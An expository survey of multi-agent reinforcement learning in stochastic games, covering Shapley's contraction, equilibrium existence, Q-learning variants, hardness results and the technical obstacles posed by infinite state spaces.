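# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in stochastic games with infinite state spaces

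## Stochastic games and learning with finitely many states

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error while other agents learn in the same environment. Its usual mathematical model is the stochastic game, or Markov game. In this model, players interact repeatedly, and their actions determine what each player earns now and which situation, or state, they face next. Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced the model for two players with opposed interests. Later uses include advertising, pricing, fisheries and game-playing programs, according to *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*.

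Most of the theory assumes that the state takes finitely many values, as a board position does. Many of the standard proofs fail when the state can take infinitely many values, as a fish stock or the speed of a car can. However, some of the best-known negative results already hold in games with only a few states, or even one.

### The model and a small example

A discounted stochastic game has $n$ players, a set $S$ of states, a set $A_i$ of actions for each player $i$, a reward function $r_i(s,a)$ for each player, a transition kernel $P(s'\mid s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Here $a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$ is the joint action. In each round the players see the state $s$ and choose their actions simultaneously, player $i$ earns $r_i(s,a)$, and chance picks the next state according to $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$. A stationary policy $\pi_i$ assigns to every state a probability distribution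 over player $i$'s actions and ignores the date and the past. If the players follow the policies $\pi=(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n)$, the value of state $s$ to player $i$ is the expected discounted sum of rewards from there:

$$V_i^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r_i(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big].$$

Shapley's original version, described in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Stochastic game*, has no discounting, but the game has a positive chance of ending at every step. This is equivalent to discounting if $\gamma$ is interpreted as the probability that play continues.

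The policies $\pi$ form an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium if no player can raise its value by more than $\varepsilon$, from any starting state, by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. With $\varepsilon=0$ this is a Nash equilibrium, which economists often call a Markov perfect equilibrium. Weaker notions use a shared random signal to recommend a joint action. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by disobeying its recommendation after seeing it, while a coarse correlated equilibrium only requires that no player gains by deciding beforehand to ignore all recommendations.

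One example has two players, Row and Column, two states, and $\gamma=1/2$. In state 1, Row chooses Top or Bottom, Column chooses Left or Right, and Column pays Row 4 if the choices match (Top with Left, Bottom with Right) and 1 otherwise. The game stays in state 1 after Top and moves to state 2 after Bottom. In state 2, both players earn nothing whatever they do, and the game returns to state 1 after one round.

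As a one-shot game, state 1 is a version of matching pennies in which both players should mix evenly and Row earns 2.5 on average. Even mixing is not an equilibrium of the stochastic game. If Column mixes evenly, Row earns 2.5 this round from either action, but Top keeps the game in state 1, where Row gets paid. Always playing Top then gives Row a discounted total of $2.5+1.25+0.625+\dots=5$, while mixing evenly gives only 4. In equilibrium Column plays Left with probability 1/3, which makes Row indifferent between Top and Bottom, and Row mixes evenly. State 1 is then worth 4 to Row and state 2 is worth 2. Each entry below is the payment plus the discounted value of the next state.

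| State 1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 4 + ½·4 = 6 | 1 + ½·4 = 3 |
| Bottom | 1 + ½·2 = 2 | 4 + ½·2 = 5 |

Against Column's mix both rows average 4, and against Row's mix both columns average 4, so neither player has a reason to move.

### Shapley's contraction

The table already contains Shapley's idea, which is to compress the whole future of the game into one number per state. Take any guess $v$ at these numbers. In each state $s$, write down the matrix game whose entries are $r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v(s')$, and let $\mathrm{val}$ stand for the amount that Row can guarantee in it by mixing well. This turns the old guess into a new one:

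$$(\Phi v)(s)=\mathrm{val}_{a,b}\Big[r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v(s')\Big].$$

The proof that $\Phi$ is a contraction, as given by Sorin, in *Discounted Stochastic Games*, uses only two facts about matrix games. Raising entries never lowers the value, and adding a constant to every entry adds that constant to the value. Suppose two guesses $v$ and $w$ differ by at most $\delta$ in every state. Then $v\le w+\delta$, so $\Phi v\le\Phi w+\gamma\delta$, and the same holds with $v$ and $w$ exchanged. Therefore

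$$\|\Phi v-\Phi w\|_\infty\le\gamma\,\|v-w\|_\infty ,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest difference over all states. By Banach's fixed-point theorem, $\Phi$ has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application leads to it from any starting guess. In the example the update amounts to $v(1)\leftarrow 2.5+\tfrac14(v(1)+v(2))$ and $v(2)\leftarrow\tfrac12 v(1)$, as long as the two guesses are less than 6 apart. Starting from (0, 0) it produces (2.5, 0), (3.125, 1.25), (3.59, 1.56) and (3.79, 1.80) on the way to (4, 2). The largest error runs 4, 2, 0.875, 0.44, 0.21, so each step at least halves it.

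It remains to show that the players can secure the fixed point $v$. If Row plays an optimal mix for each state's matrix game, then in every round the expected reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of the next state is at least the value of the current state, whatever Column does. When we multiply the inequality for round $t$ by $\gamma^t$ and sum over $t$, the intermediate values cancel, so Row's expected discounted total from state $s$ is at least $v(s)$. By the same argument, Column can hold Row to $v(s)$, so both players have stationary optimal policies. If Row's mix falls short of optimal by at most $\varepsilon$ in each matrix game, Row's total is still at least $v(s) - \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$.

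### Equilibria without a contraction

If Column receives the same reward as Row instead of paying it, the example has three stationary equilibria. In the first, the players choose Top and Left, and state 1 is worth 8 to each of them. In the second, they choose Bottom and Right, and it is worth 16/3, but neither gains by switching alone. In the third, they use the same mixed policies as before, and it is worth 4. A contraction has only one fixed point, so in general-sum games, where the players' interests need not be opposed or identical, there is not always a contraction on value functions whose fixed points are the equilibrium values.

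The existence theorem for these games therefore needs another tool. The theorem goes back to Fink (1964), in *Equilibrium in a Stochastic n-Person Game*, and to Takahashi, in the same journal volume. Sorin's version of the proof uses a fixed point in the space of policies. Start from any stationary policies $\pi$ and compute the values $V_i^\pi$. In each state, form the one-shot game in which player $i$ earns $r_i(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)V_i^\pi(s')$, and let $T(\pi)$ be the set of all policies that, in every state, give each player a best reply to $\pi$ in that one-shot game. Kakutani's theorem says that such a set-valued map has a point with $\pi\in T(\pi)$ if its domain is compact and convex, its values are non-empty, compact and convex, and it is upper semicontinuous (if $\pi_n\to\pi$ and $\sigma_n\in T(\pi_n)$ converges to $\sigma$, then $\sigma\in T(\pi)$). These conditions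 are easy to verify with finitely many states and actions, because a policy profile is a finite list of probabilities, mixtures of best replies are best replies, and $V^\pi$ varies continuously with $\pi$. With a continuum of states, the space of policies no longer provides all of these properties at once, and this is the first step at which the argument fails.

At a fixed point no player gains by deviating for one round, and the telescoping sum from Shapley's proof extends this to every deviation, including history-dependent ones. Hansen and Nie (2025) write out Takahashi's map for turn-based games in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria*. This version acts on values and policies together, updating the values by one step and pairing them with every policy that is optimal one step ahead.

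Neither proof shows how to find the equilibrium, which can be complicated. Hansen and Nie recall a game by Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman in which two players each control one state, with two actions there, and the only stationary equilibrium is mixed. They also construct three-player games with rational data whose unique stationary equilibrium contains irrational probabilities.

### Learning from samples

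Suppose that all players but one hold their stationary policies fixed. The remaining player then faces a Markov decision process, that is, a stochastic game with a single player, as Neyman, in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, points out. For such a problem there is a standard learning rule, Q-learning, which requires no knowledge of $P$ or $r$. The agent keeps a table $Q(s,a)$ of estimated values for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. When it takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, earns $r_t$ and lands in $s_{t+1}$, it corrects one entry:

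$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha_t\Big[r_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')-Q(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

The bracket is the difference between the estimate from the new sample and the table's previous value, and the step size $\alpha_t$ sets how much of that difference is added to the table. The rule is based on Shapley's operator with one player, where the matrix value reduces to a maximum. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the table converges to the true optimal values. Learning from samples is slower than exact dynamic programming. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts the geometric rate of the exact method with the sublinear rate of the sampled version.

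An independent learner applies this rule to its own actions and rewards and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This causes a problem in the zero-sum example. While Column mixes evenly, Row's entries for state 1 approach 5 for Top and 3.75 for Bottom, so Row moves to Top. Column then does better by switching to Right, which changes the correct entries to 3.67 for Top and 5.33 for Bottom. Row's table still favors Top because its samples, though accurate when Row collected them, are out of date. Column has a similar problem with the transitions. Its own actions never influence the next state, but from its point of view the chance of staying in state 1 changes whenever Row changes its mix. According to Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the reduction to a single-agent problem is correct when the opponents' policies are fixed and fails when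 the opponents learn.

One remedy is to keep all agents' policies constant during long exploration phases, when agents update only their Q-tables, and to revise the policies at the end of each phase. In *Finite-Sample Analysis of Decentralized Q-Learning for Stochastic Games*, Gao, Ma and colleagues (2021) analyse an algorithm of Arslan and Yüksel that does this.

Joint-action learners instead observe everyone's actions and keep a table $Q(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$ over joint actions. Its entries have a fixed meaning, because $r$ and $P$ do not depend on anybody's policy once the full joint action is known. The maximum in the update has to change, since an agent no longer chooses the whole joint action. Littman's minimax-Q (1994) replaces the maximum with the value of the matrix game, which gives a sampled form of Shapley's iteration for zero-sum games. Hu and Wellman's Nash-Q (2003) uses the payoffs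 of a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, and Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin (2026), in *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, note that its convergence proof needs restrictive assumptions. The common-reward example shows why, since the one-shot game in state 1 has several equilibria and the learners would have to pick the same one every time. The tables also grow quickly with the number of agents. With ten agents and two actions each, a joint-action learner stores 1,024 numbers per state and an independent learner stores two.

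### What "convergence" can mean

In theorems about learning in games, "convergence" can mean quite different things. Sometimes it means only that the values converge to their equilibrium values, which does not guarantee that the strategies form an equilibrium. In the zero-sum example, if both players always mix evenly, Row's values are the equilibrium values, 4 and 2, yet Row could gain 1 by moving to Top.

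Convergence of policies is the stronger claim that the policies in force at time $t$ approach an equilibrium, or end up within $\varepsilon$ of one. Many authors call this last-iterate convergence to distinguish it from results on average play, which concern how often each joint action (or joint policy) has occurred so far. Results on average play are usually proved through regret, the difference between what a player earned and what the best fixed policy would have earned in hindsight. When every player's average regret goes to zero, the empirical distribution of play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria, although play itself may cycle forever. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, treat period-by-period behaviour and long-run frequencies separately.

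Averaging raises a difficulty in stochastic games, which Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* for games in which one player controls all transitions. The record of play in these games is a probability distribution over stationary policies. To reproduce it, the players must make one shared draw at the start and keep to the result, which correlates their behaviour across states and across visits to the same state. A stationary joint policy cannot produce this correlation because it draws afresh on every visit.

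Finally, some algorithms guarantee only that each new policy is nearly a best reply to the policies the others have just used. In the zero-sum example, the policies then cycle forever, because the best reply to Top is Right, to Right is Bottom, to Bottom is Left, and to Left is Top. The guarantee leads to an equilibrium only if the game satisfies an extra condition, such as weak acyclicity, which means that from any starting point some sequence of single-player best replies ends in an equilibrium.

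### What is out of reach with finitely many states

A one-shot game played repeatedly is a stochastic game with one state, so every obstacle to learning in one-shot games carries over. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) proved the most important one in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*. They call a learning dynamic uncoupled if the way a player adjusts its strategy may depend on the other players' current strategies but not on their payoff functions. Without assuming anything about rationality, they show that no smooth uncoupled dynamic in continuous time has the equilibrium as a stable limit in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

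Their finite example has three players with two strategies each. Every player $i$ wants to mismatch the next player in the circle, with a payoff parameter $a_i$ close to 1. In the unique equilibrium, player $i$ plays its first strategy with probability $a_{i-1}/(a_{i-1}+1)$, which depends only on the previous player's payoff. When all parameters are 1, everyone mixes evenly. If player 3's parameter changes slightly, the equilibrium moves to $(y,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ for some $y$ near one half, and the dynamic must be at rest there. Player 1's payoffs have not changed, so an uncoupled player 1 must also stand still at $(y,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ in the original game, for every such $y$. The same argument applies to the other two players, so the matrix that governs small disturbances has zeros along its diagonal and its eigenvalues sum to zero. They therefore cannot all have negative real parts,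 as stability would require.

The theorem still allows some positive results. Uncoupled dynamics reach correlated equilibria, and they reach Nash equilibria in special families such as two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games (where a single function tracks every player's gain from deviating). Hart and Mas-Colell remark that in such a family a player's own payoffs already give information about the opponent's. The theorem also allows random search that stays near an equilibrium most of the time but leaves repeatedly.

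Linear programming finds coarse correlated equilibria quickly in one-shot games, but stationary ones are hard to compute in games with more than one state. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that computing even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems whose solutions exist by fixed-point arguments like Kakutani's, and complexity theorists believe the hardest of them have no efficient general algorithm. The result holds even with two players, a constant discount factor, a constant error, and only one player acting in each state. The last restriction explains much of the proof, because when only one player acts, a shared signal has nothing to coordinate, and a coarse correlated equilibrium is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium.

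The difficulty comes from requiring the policy to be stationary. If the policy may depend on the date, one can cut the game off after roughly $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ rounds, solve the last round as a one-shot game, and work backwards, solving a small linear program at each step. A stationary policy has to be its own continuation, so there is no last round to start from. Daskalakis and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns a date-dependent coarse correlated equilibrium from play, and the number of samples it needs grows only linearly in the number of agents.

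Farina and colleagues have since shown that the hardness does not depend on players taking turns. Computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium remains PPAD-complete when one player controls every transition, as Row does in the example above, with two actions per player and any fixed discount factor of at least 1/16. Their construction does not force the equilibrium to be a Nash equilibrium. If the equilibrium conditions must hold at every state, the result holds at a constant error without any unproved conjecture. If they must hold only on average over the starting state, hardness at a constant error depends on an unproved conjecture, but hardness at an error that shrinks polynomially with the size of the game does not.

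These results concern computation time, whereas the impossibility theorem concerns information. If PPAD-hard problems cannot be solved in polynomial time, as is commonly believed, then no learning algorithm can reach a stationary equilibrium quickly in every game. PPAD-hardness does not rule out an algorithm that reaches one eventually.

### Guarantees from 2026

Donmez, Arslantas and Sayin (2026), in *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games*, give a policy-convergence result for independent learners, each of which observes the state and its own reward but not the others' actions. Each agent updates a local Q-table quickly, moves its policy towards the best reply to that table more slowly, and updates a value estimate slowest of all. The policies are therefore nearly fixed while the Q-tables adjust to them. The agents reach an approximate Nash equilibrium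 in two-player zero-sum games and in games where any number of agents share one reward, with an error proportional to how often they explore at random. The shared-reward case is harder because different equilibria can have different values (8, 16/3 and 4 in the small example) and value iteration may no longer contract.

Kiremitci and colleagues cover general finite games, and avoid the impossibility theorem by letting agents send each other one bit per round. During exploration, the agents try pure stationary policies at random. An agent may signal "content" only if its policy is within its own tolerance of a best reply, and it is more likely to do so the more it earns. All agents therefore signal "content" together only at approximate equilibria, most often at those with high total welfare. They then commit to the joint policy for which they have seen this happen most often. Expected regret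 against the best such equilibrium grows logarithmically with time.

So the bits reveal information about the others' payoffs, which an uncoupled dynamic excludes. The tolerance also matters, because a pure equilibrium may not exist. In the zero-sum example, starting from state 1, the pure pair closest to equilibrium is Top with Right, and Row can still gain 10/3 by deviating from it, nearly the whole value of the game. The search also runs over complete policies, and two agents with two actions each and ten states have more than a million joint pure policies.

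Etesami (2026), in *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains*, restricts the dynamics instead. Each player has its own finite state, which only its own actions affect, but its reward may depend on all players' states and actions. Players maximise long-run average reward, and each observes only its own state and payoff and makes one update per time step. If the local chains mix at a uniform rate and every local state keeps being visited, average regret falls as $T^{-1/2}$ up to logarithmic factors for arbitrary rewards, so average play is an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. Convergence of the policies themselves to an ε-equilibrium requires a further condition, variational stability, which roughly means that the players' combined payoff gradients always point back towards the equilibrium. The bound depends on how long each player needs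 to visit its own states, so with ten players who have ten states each, a player has to cover only its own ten states rather than the ten billion joint states.

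## What finite states supply and what general state spaces lack

Etesami's regret bound relies on each player having only finitely many states of its own. Other recent guarantees depend on finiteness just as directly. *Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, introduces an equilibrium notion that standard learning algorithms approach at an explicit rate in finite discounted games. The proof reduces learning to keeping regret small at each state and evaluating the current joint policy accurately. If the state is a real number that moves with some noise, a learner sees each state at most once, so there are no repeated visits over which to sum regret at a single state.

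When the state set is finite, a proof can rely on four things: a table with one entry per state, a compact set of policies on which values are continuous, repeated visits to the same states, and no need to check that the expected values in the definitions exist (measurability). None of these carries over in its usual form to a continuum of states. A countable but unbounded state, such as the length of a queue, mainly removes the repeated visits, but it also makes the table harder to use if rewards grow with the state.

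### The table

With $m$ states, a value function is a list of $m$ numbers. A computer can store it, and any bounded sequence of such lists has a convergent subsequence. With states in $[0,1]$, the value function is an arbitrary function on an interval, and neither statement holds.

Shapley's contraction argument largely carries over to general state spaces. Bounded functions form a complete space when the distance between two functions is their largest difference, and Banach's theorem requires nothing more of the space. Kara, Saldi and Yüksel (2021) apply this to a single agent in *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces*. If rewards are bounded and continuous and the next-state distribution varies continuously in a weak sense (defined below), the one-step update maps bounded continuous functions to bounded continuous functions and contracts by the discount factor, so the exact value function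 exists and iteration converges to it. But nobody can carry out the iteration, because each step requires an integral at each of uncountably many states. The usual solution is to group the states into finitely many cells and store one entry per cell. *Quantizer Design for Finite Model Approximations, Model Learning, and Quantized Q-Learning* (2025) studies how to choose the cells when the state space is unbounded.

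Unbounded rewards cause a different problem. If the cost per round equals the length of a queue that grows by at most one customer per round, the largest difference between two guesses at the value function can be infinite, so the contraction argument does not apply. Dividing the difference at length $x$ by $c+x$ before taking the maximum fixes this. The weight grows by a factor of at most $1+1/c$ per round, so the update contracts by $\gamma(1+1/c)$, which is 0.99 for $\gamma=0.9$ and $c=10$.

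### Compactness and continuous values

The existence proof for general-sum games needs a single notion of convergence under which the set of stationary policies is compact and values depend continuously on policies. Saldi, Arslan and Yüksel (2024), in *General-Sum Markov Games with Borel Spaces*, say that the main obstacle to extending Fink's proof to uncountable state spaces is the lack of such a notion.

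The conflict appears in a small game where the state is a fresh uniform draw from $[0,1]$ in every round, whatever the players do. Two players each choose Red, Blue or Safe. Safe always gives a reward of 0.6. Red or Blue gives 1 if the other player chooses the same colour and 0 otherwise. Let $\sigma_n$ be the policy that divides $[0,1]$ into $2^n$ equal intervals and alternates between Red and Blue across them. If both players use $\sigma_n$, they match in every state and each receive 1 per round, so the pair is an equilibrium for every $n$.

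If convergence means that the action probabilities converge at almost every state, then no subsequence of the $\sigma_n$ converges, because any two of these policies disagree on half of the states. So the set of policies is not compact. It is compact under a weaker notion, in which policies converge if the average probability of each action over every interval of states converges. Under this notion, $\sigma_n$ converges to the policy that mixes Red and Blue evenly at every state. But two players who mix independently match only half the time, so they earn 0.5 each, and either would do better with Safe. The limit of these equilibria is therefore not an equilibrium, which violates the upper semicontinuity that Kakutani's theorem requires.

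The limit loses the coordination between the players. Along the sequence, the fine pattern of states acts as a shared coin flip, and the players' joint behaviour converges to a correlated policy in which both play Red half the time and both play Blue otherwise. This is why correlated equilibria are easier to obtain on a continuum. *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games* (He and Sun, 2017) cites existence proofs that add a public randomisation device to the game.

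Countable state spaces avoid this conflict. If each player has finitely many actions, the set of policies is compact under state-by-state convergence. With bounded rewards, the values are also continuous, because discounting makes the far future negligible and each next-state distribution puts nearly all its probability on finitely many states. The fixed-point argument then works, and He and Sun list both finite and countable state spaces as cases that early papers settled.

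### Returning to the same state

Q-learning needs infinitely many visits to every state-action pair, which Kara and colleagues call infeasible on a continuum. If the noise has a density, the chance of hitting any particular state is zero, and a learner almost surely never returns to the exact state it has left. A finite chain, by contrast, always has some states that it visits infinitely often, at a positive long-run frequency. With persistent exploration, Etesami obtains a positive long-run frequency for every local state-action pair.

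In a countably infinite state space, the state can grow without limit, so that a learner visits each state only finitely many times. An example is a game whose state is the length of a queue. In each round the queue gains or loses one customer, except that an empty queue stays empty instead of losing one. Two players serve the queue, and each chooses to work or rest. The chance of losing a customer is 0.2 if nobody works, 0.4 if one player works and 0.6 if both do. If both always work, the queue has the long-run distribution $\tfrac13(\tfrac23)^k$ over lengths $k$, so it is empty a third of the time and has length 20 in about one round in 10,000. If only one player ever works, the queue grows without limit. Starting from empty, it spends on average five rounds at each length before leaving that length for good, so a learner gets about five samples per length to split between two actions.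 If the chance of losing a customer were exactly 0.5, the queue would return to every length infinitely often, but the average wait between returns would be infinite.

The usual substitute for repeated visits to a state is repeated visits to sets of states. A Markov chain is Harris recurrent if there is some non-zero measure $\varphi$ such that, from every starting state, the chain enters every set $B$ with $\varphi(B)>0$ infinitely often with probability one. It is positive Harris recurrent if it also has an invariant probability distribution $\mu$, meaning that if the state has distribution $\mu$ in one round, it has distribution $\mu$ in the next. The invariant distribution is then unique, and the long-run fraction of rounds the chain spends in $B$ equals $\mu(B)$ from every starting state. The queue has this property with two workers but not with one.

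For a single agent, positive Harris recurrence under one exploration policy is enough. Kara and colleagues assume a slightly weaker condition, a unique invariant distribution, which positive Harris recurrence implies. In a game, the chain also depends on the other players' policies, which change. Altabaa, Yongacoglu and Yüksel (2023), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Space Stochastic Games*, therefore assume positive Harris recurrence under every joint policy that their agents might use, including exploration. The queue game violates this assumption. If one player's policy is to work and the other's is to rest, and both try a random action equally often, the expected number of workers is still one, so the chance of losing a customer stays at 0.4 however much they explore. Both papers separately assume that every combination of cell and action recurs infinitely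 often, because recurrence does not guarantee visits to a cell to which $\mu$ gives probability zero.

### Measurable policies

With finitely many states, any rule from states to actions is a valid policy. This can fail on a continuum. Suppose the next state is uniform on $[0,1]$ and Column plays Left on a set of states so irregular that it has no well-defined length. (Such sets exist if one accepts the axiom of choice.) Then neither the probability that Column plays Left in the next round nor Row's expected reward is defined. Authors therefore allow only measurable policies, for which such probabilities exist, and assume a standard Borel state space, meaning a Borel subset of a complete separable metric space. Under these conditions, a starting state and a joint policy determine a unique probability distribution over infinite histories, by the Ionescu Tulcea theorem. Saldi and colleagues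 use this result to define the players' costs.

Because of this restriction, a proof must also show that the best replies it constructs are measurable. With finitely many actions this is easy, because the states where each action is optimal form a measurable set and ties can go to the lowest-numbered action. With a continuum of actions, the best attainable payoff is a supremum over uncountably many functions, which need not be measurable even if each function is. Continuity in the action and compact action sets usually solve this problem. Kara and colleagues avoid it by first replacing the action set with a finite one, which causes only a small loss under weak continuity.

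The one-shot game at each state may have several equilibria, so the proof must choose one at every state in a way that makes the choice a measurable function of the state. Saldi and colleagues credit Rieder with a selection argument of this kind for finite-horizon games. The resulting policies and values are measurable but may have no further regularity.

### Four conditions on the transition kernel

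On a finite set, a next-state distribution is a list of probabilities, and there is only one reasonable sense in which such lists converge. On a continuum there are several, and theorems differ in the one they need. Let $(x_n,a_n)$ converge to $(x,a)$, and write $P_n$ and $P$ for the corresponding next-state distributions. In the terms that Feinberg, Kasyanov and Zgurovsky (2014), in *Convergence of Probability Measures and Markov Decision Models with Incomplete Information*, use, the kernel is

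- weakly continuous if $\int g\,dP_n\to\int g\,dP$ for every bounded continuous function $g$;
- setwise continuous if the same holds for every bounded measurable function $g$;
- continuous in total variation if $\sup_{|g|\le 1}\big|\int g\,dP_n-\int g\,dP\big|\to 0$, where $g$ ranges over measurable functions.

Total variation continuity implies setwise continuity, which implies weak continuity. Setwise continuity means that $P_n(B)\to P(B)$ for every measurable set $B$, and Feinberg and colleagues show that checking open sets is enough. Total variation continuity makes this convergence uniform over all measurable sets. The supremum above is twice the largest difference $|P_n(B)-P(B)|$, so it lies between 0 and 2. He and Sun omit the factor of two, which matters when comparing constants.

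The three notions of convergence coincide on a countable set of outcomes if the probability of each outcome converges to its limit. *Partially Observable Total-Cost Markov Decision Processes with Weakly Continuous Transition Probabilities* (2014) gives a short proof. Finitely many outcomes carry all but $\varepsilon$ of the limiting probability. The probabilities of those outcomes converge, so eventually at most $2\varepsilon$ lies elsewhere, and the total difference goes to zero. Papers on finite games therefore don't need to mention the three notions.

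A deterministic rule $x'=f(x,a)$ with $f$ continuous gives a weakly continuous kernel, because $\int g(y)\,P(dy\mid x,a)=g(f(x,a))$ is continuous in $(x,a)$ for every bounded continuous $g$. The kernel is not setwise continuous unless $f$ is locally constant. For example, if $x'=x/2$ and $B=\{1/4\}$, the next state lies in $B$ with probability one from $x=1/2$ and with probability zero from any other state, however close to $1/2$.

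A transition kernel can be only weakly continuous even when the dynamics are noisy. Suppose the state is a car's position and speed, the next position is the current position plus the current speed, and random disturbances affect only the speed. The current state then determines the next position exactly, so the next-state distribution lies on a line in the plane, and the kernel is only weakly continuous. Kara and colleagues list other models that are weakly continuous but fail the stronger conditions, including problems in which the state is an agent's belief about something it cannot observe, and control problems in which the state is the distribution of a large population.

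To separate setwise from total variation continuity, let state $1/n$ lead to a next state in $[0,2\pi]$ with density $(1+\sin ny)/2\pi$, and let state 0 lead to the uniform distribution. (States between $1/(n+1)$ and $1/n$ can mix the two neighbouring densities.) For any bounded measurable $g$, the integral of $g(y)\sin ny$ goes to zero by the Riemann–Lebesgue lemma, since the oscillations cancel. The kernel is thus setwise continuous at 0. The total variation distance, however, is

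$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi}|\sin ny|\,dy=\frac{2}{\pi}\approx 0.64$$

for every $n$. The set where $\sin ny$ is positive has probability 0.5 under the uniform distribution and about 0.82 under the other, but it is a different set for each $n$, and setwise convergence only concerns sets that stay the same.

The difference can matter to an agent that learns from its observations. The 2014 paper on partially observable processes has a similar example with densities that alternate between 0 and 2 on ever finer intervals of $[0,1]$. An observer knows that the system is in one of two equally likely conditions. Observations are uniform in one condition and follow the alternating density in the other. However fine the intervals, one observation moves the observer's belief in the alternating condition from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 0. In the limit, observations are uniform in both conditions, so the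 belief stays at 1/2.

Distributions can fail to converge setwise even when their cumulative distribution functions converge uniformly. Feinberg and colleagues give an example in which distributions with densities converge in this way to a limit that puts all its probability on the Cantor set. That set has length zero, so every distribution in the sequence gives it probability zero. *Finite Model Approximations for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes with Discounted Cost* (2017) points out that discrete distributions never converge in total variation to one with a density. The empirical distribution of a learner's observed next states is discrete. If the true distribution has a density, the empirical distribution converges to it weakly but never setwise, because the set of all points ever sampled has probability one under every empirical distribution and zero under the true one.

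Additive Gaussian noise satisfies all three conditions. If $x'=f(x,a)+\sigma w$ with $f$ continuous and $w$ standard normal, moving the mean by $d$ changes the distribution by at most $0.8\,d/\sigma$ in total variation. The bound weakens as $\sigma$ shrinks, and at $\sigma=0$ the transitions are only weakly continuous. Kara and colleagues note that any noise with a continuous density gives total variation continuity. *Equilibrium Learning in Unbounded Stochastic Games with Gaussian Transitions* (2026) studies general-sum games with Gaussian noise on all of $\mathbb{R}^n$. Because the space is unbounded, the paper uses a restricted notion of ε-equilibrium: for any starting state in a given compact set, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, although play may later leave that set.

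The absolute continuity condition requires one fixed measure $\lambda$ with respect to which every next-state distribution has a density, whatever the state and actions. He and Sun assume it together with total variation continuity in the actions, but they require no continuity in the state. A kernel that draws the next state uniformly from $[0,\tfrac12]$ if $x<\tfrac12$ and from $[\tfrac12,1]$ otherwise satisfies their assumptions but is not even weakly continuous. The rule $x'=x/2$ fails the absolute continuity condition because $\lambda$ would need to give positive weight to each of uncountably many points.

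| Next state | Weak | Setwise | Total variation | Common density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x'=x/2$, no noise | yes | no | no | no |
| density $(1+\sin ny)/2\pi$ from state $1/n$ | yes | yes | no | yes |
| $x'=f(x,a)$ plus Gaussian noise, $f$ continuous | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| uniform draw from a half that switches at $x=1/2$ | no | no | no | yes |

No row has setwise continuity without a common density, and no kernel that is setwise continuous in state and actions jointly can lack one. Choose a countable dense set of state-action pairs and let $\lambda$ be a weighted average of their next-state distributions, with positive weights. If $\lambda(B)=0$, then $P(B\mid x,a)$ is zero at all the chosen pairs and, by continuity, everywhere. Saldi and colleagues say their setwise condition covers kernels that may have no density. This is true for a reference measure chosen in advance, such as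 length, but some common reference measure always exists. Their condition is still weaker than He and Sun's in one respect, because it does not require total variation continuity in the actions.

### Why values jump in general-sum games

Setwise continuity matters in games because value functions can have jumps even when rewards and transitions are continuous. Suppose that Column plays Left for $x<1/2$ and Right for $x\ge 1/2$, that Row earns 1 for matching Column and 0 otherwise, and that each new state is drawn independently and uniformly from $[0,1]$. If Row can also switch at $1/2$, it always matches, and its value is $1/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. If Row groups the states into fifths and plays one action on all of $[0.4,0.6)$, it matches on only one side of $1/2$ within that interval, and its value jumps by 1 at $1/2$.

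A player without any such restriction can face the same jump. Let Column earn 0 from Left and $x-\tfrac12$ from Right in state $x$, and let Row earn 1 whenever Column plays Left and 0 otherwise. Both reward functions are continuous in the state. If the players' actions do not affect the next state, in every equilibrium Column plays Left when $x<\tfrac12$ and Right when $x>\tfrac12$. Row's reward therefore falls from 1 to 0 at $x=\tfrac12$, whatever Row plays.

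In a zero-sum game, Row's payoff does not jump where Column switches actions, because Column is indifferent at that point and so Row is too. Under weak continuity, Shapley's operator maps continuous functions to continuous functions, and the value of the game is continuous, as is the optimal value of a team whose members share one reward. Saldi and colleagues therefore need only weak continuity for these two classes but require setwise continuity for general-sum games. Weak continuity does not ensure that the value of a best reply to a fixed opponent policy is continuous. If that policy jumps, the value can be discontinuous in any class of games.

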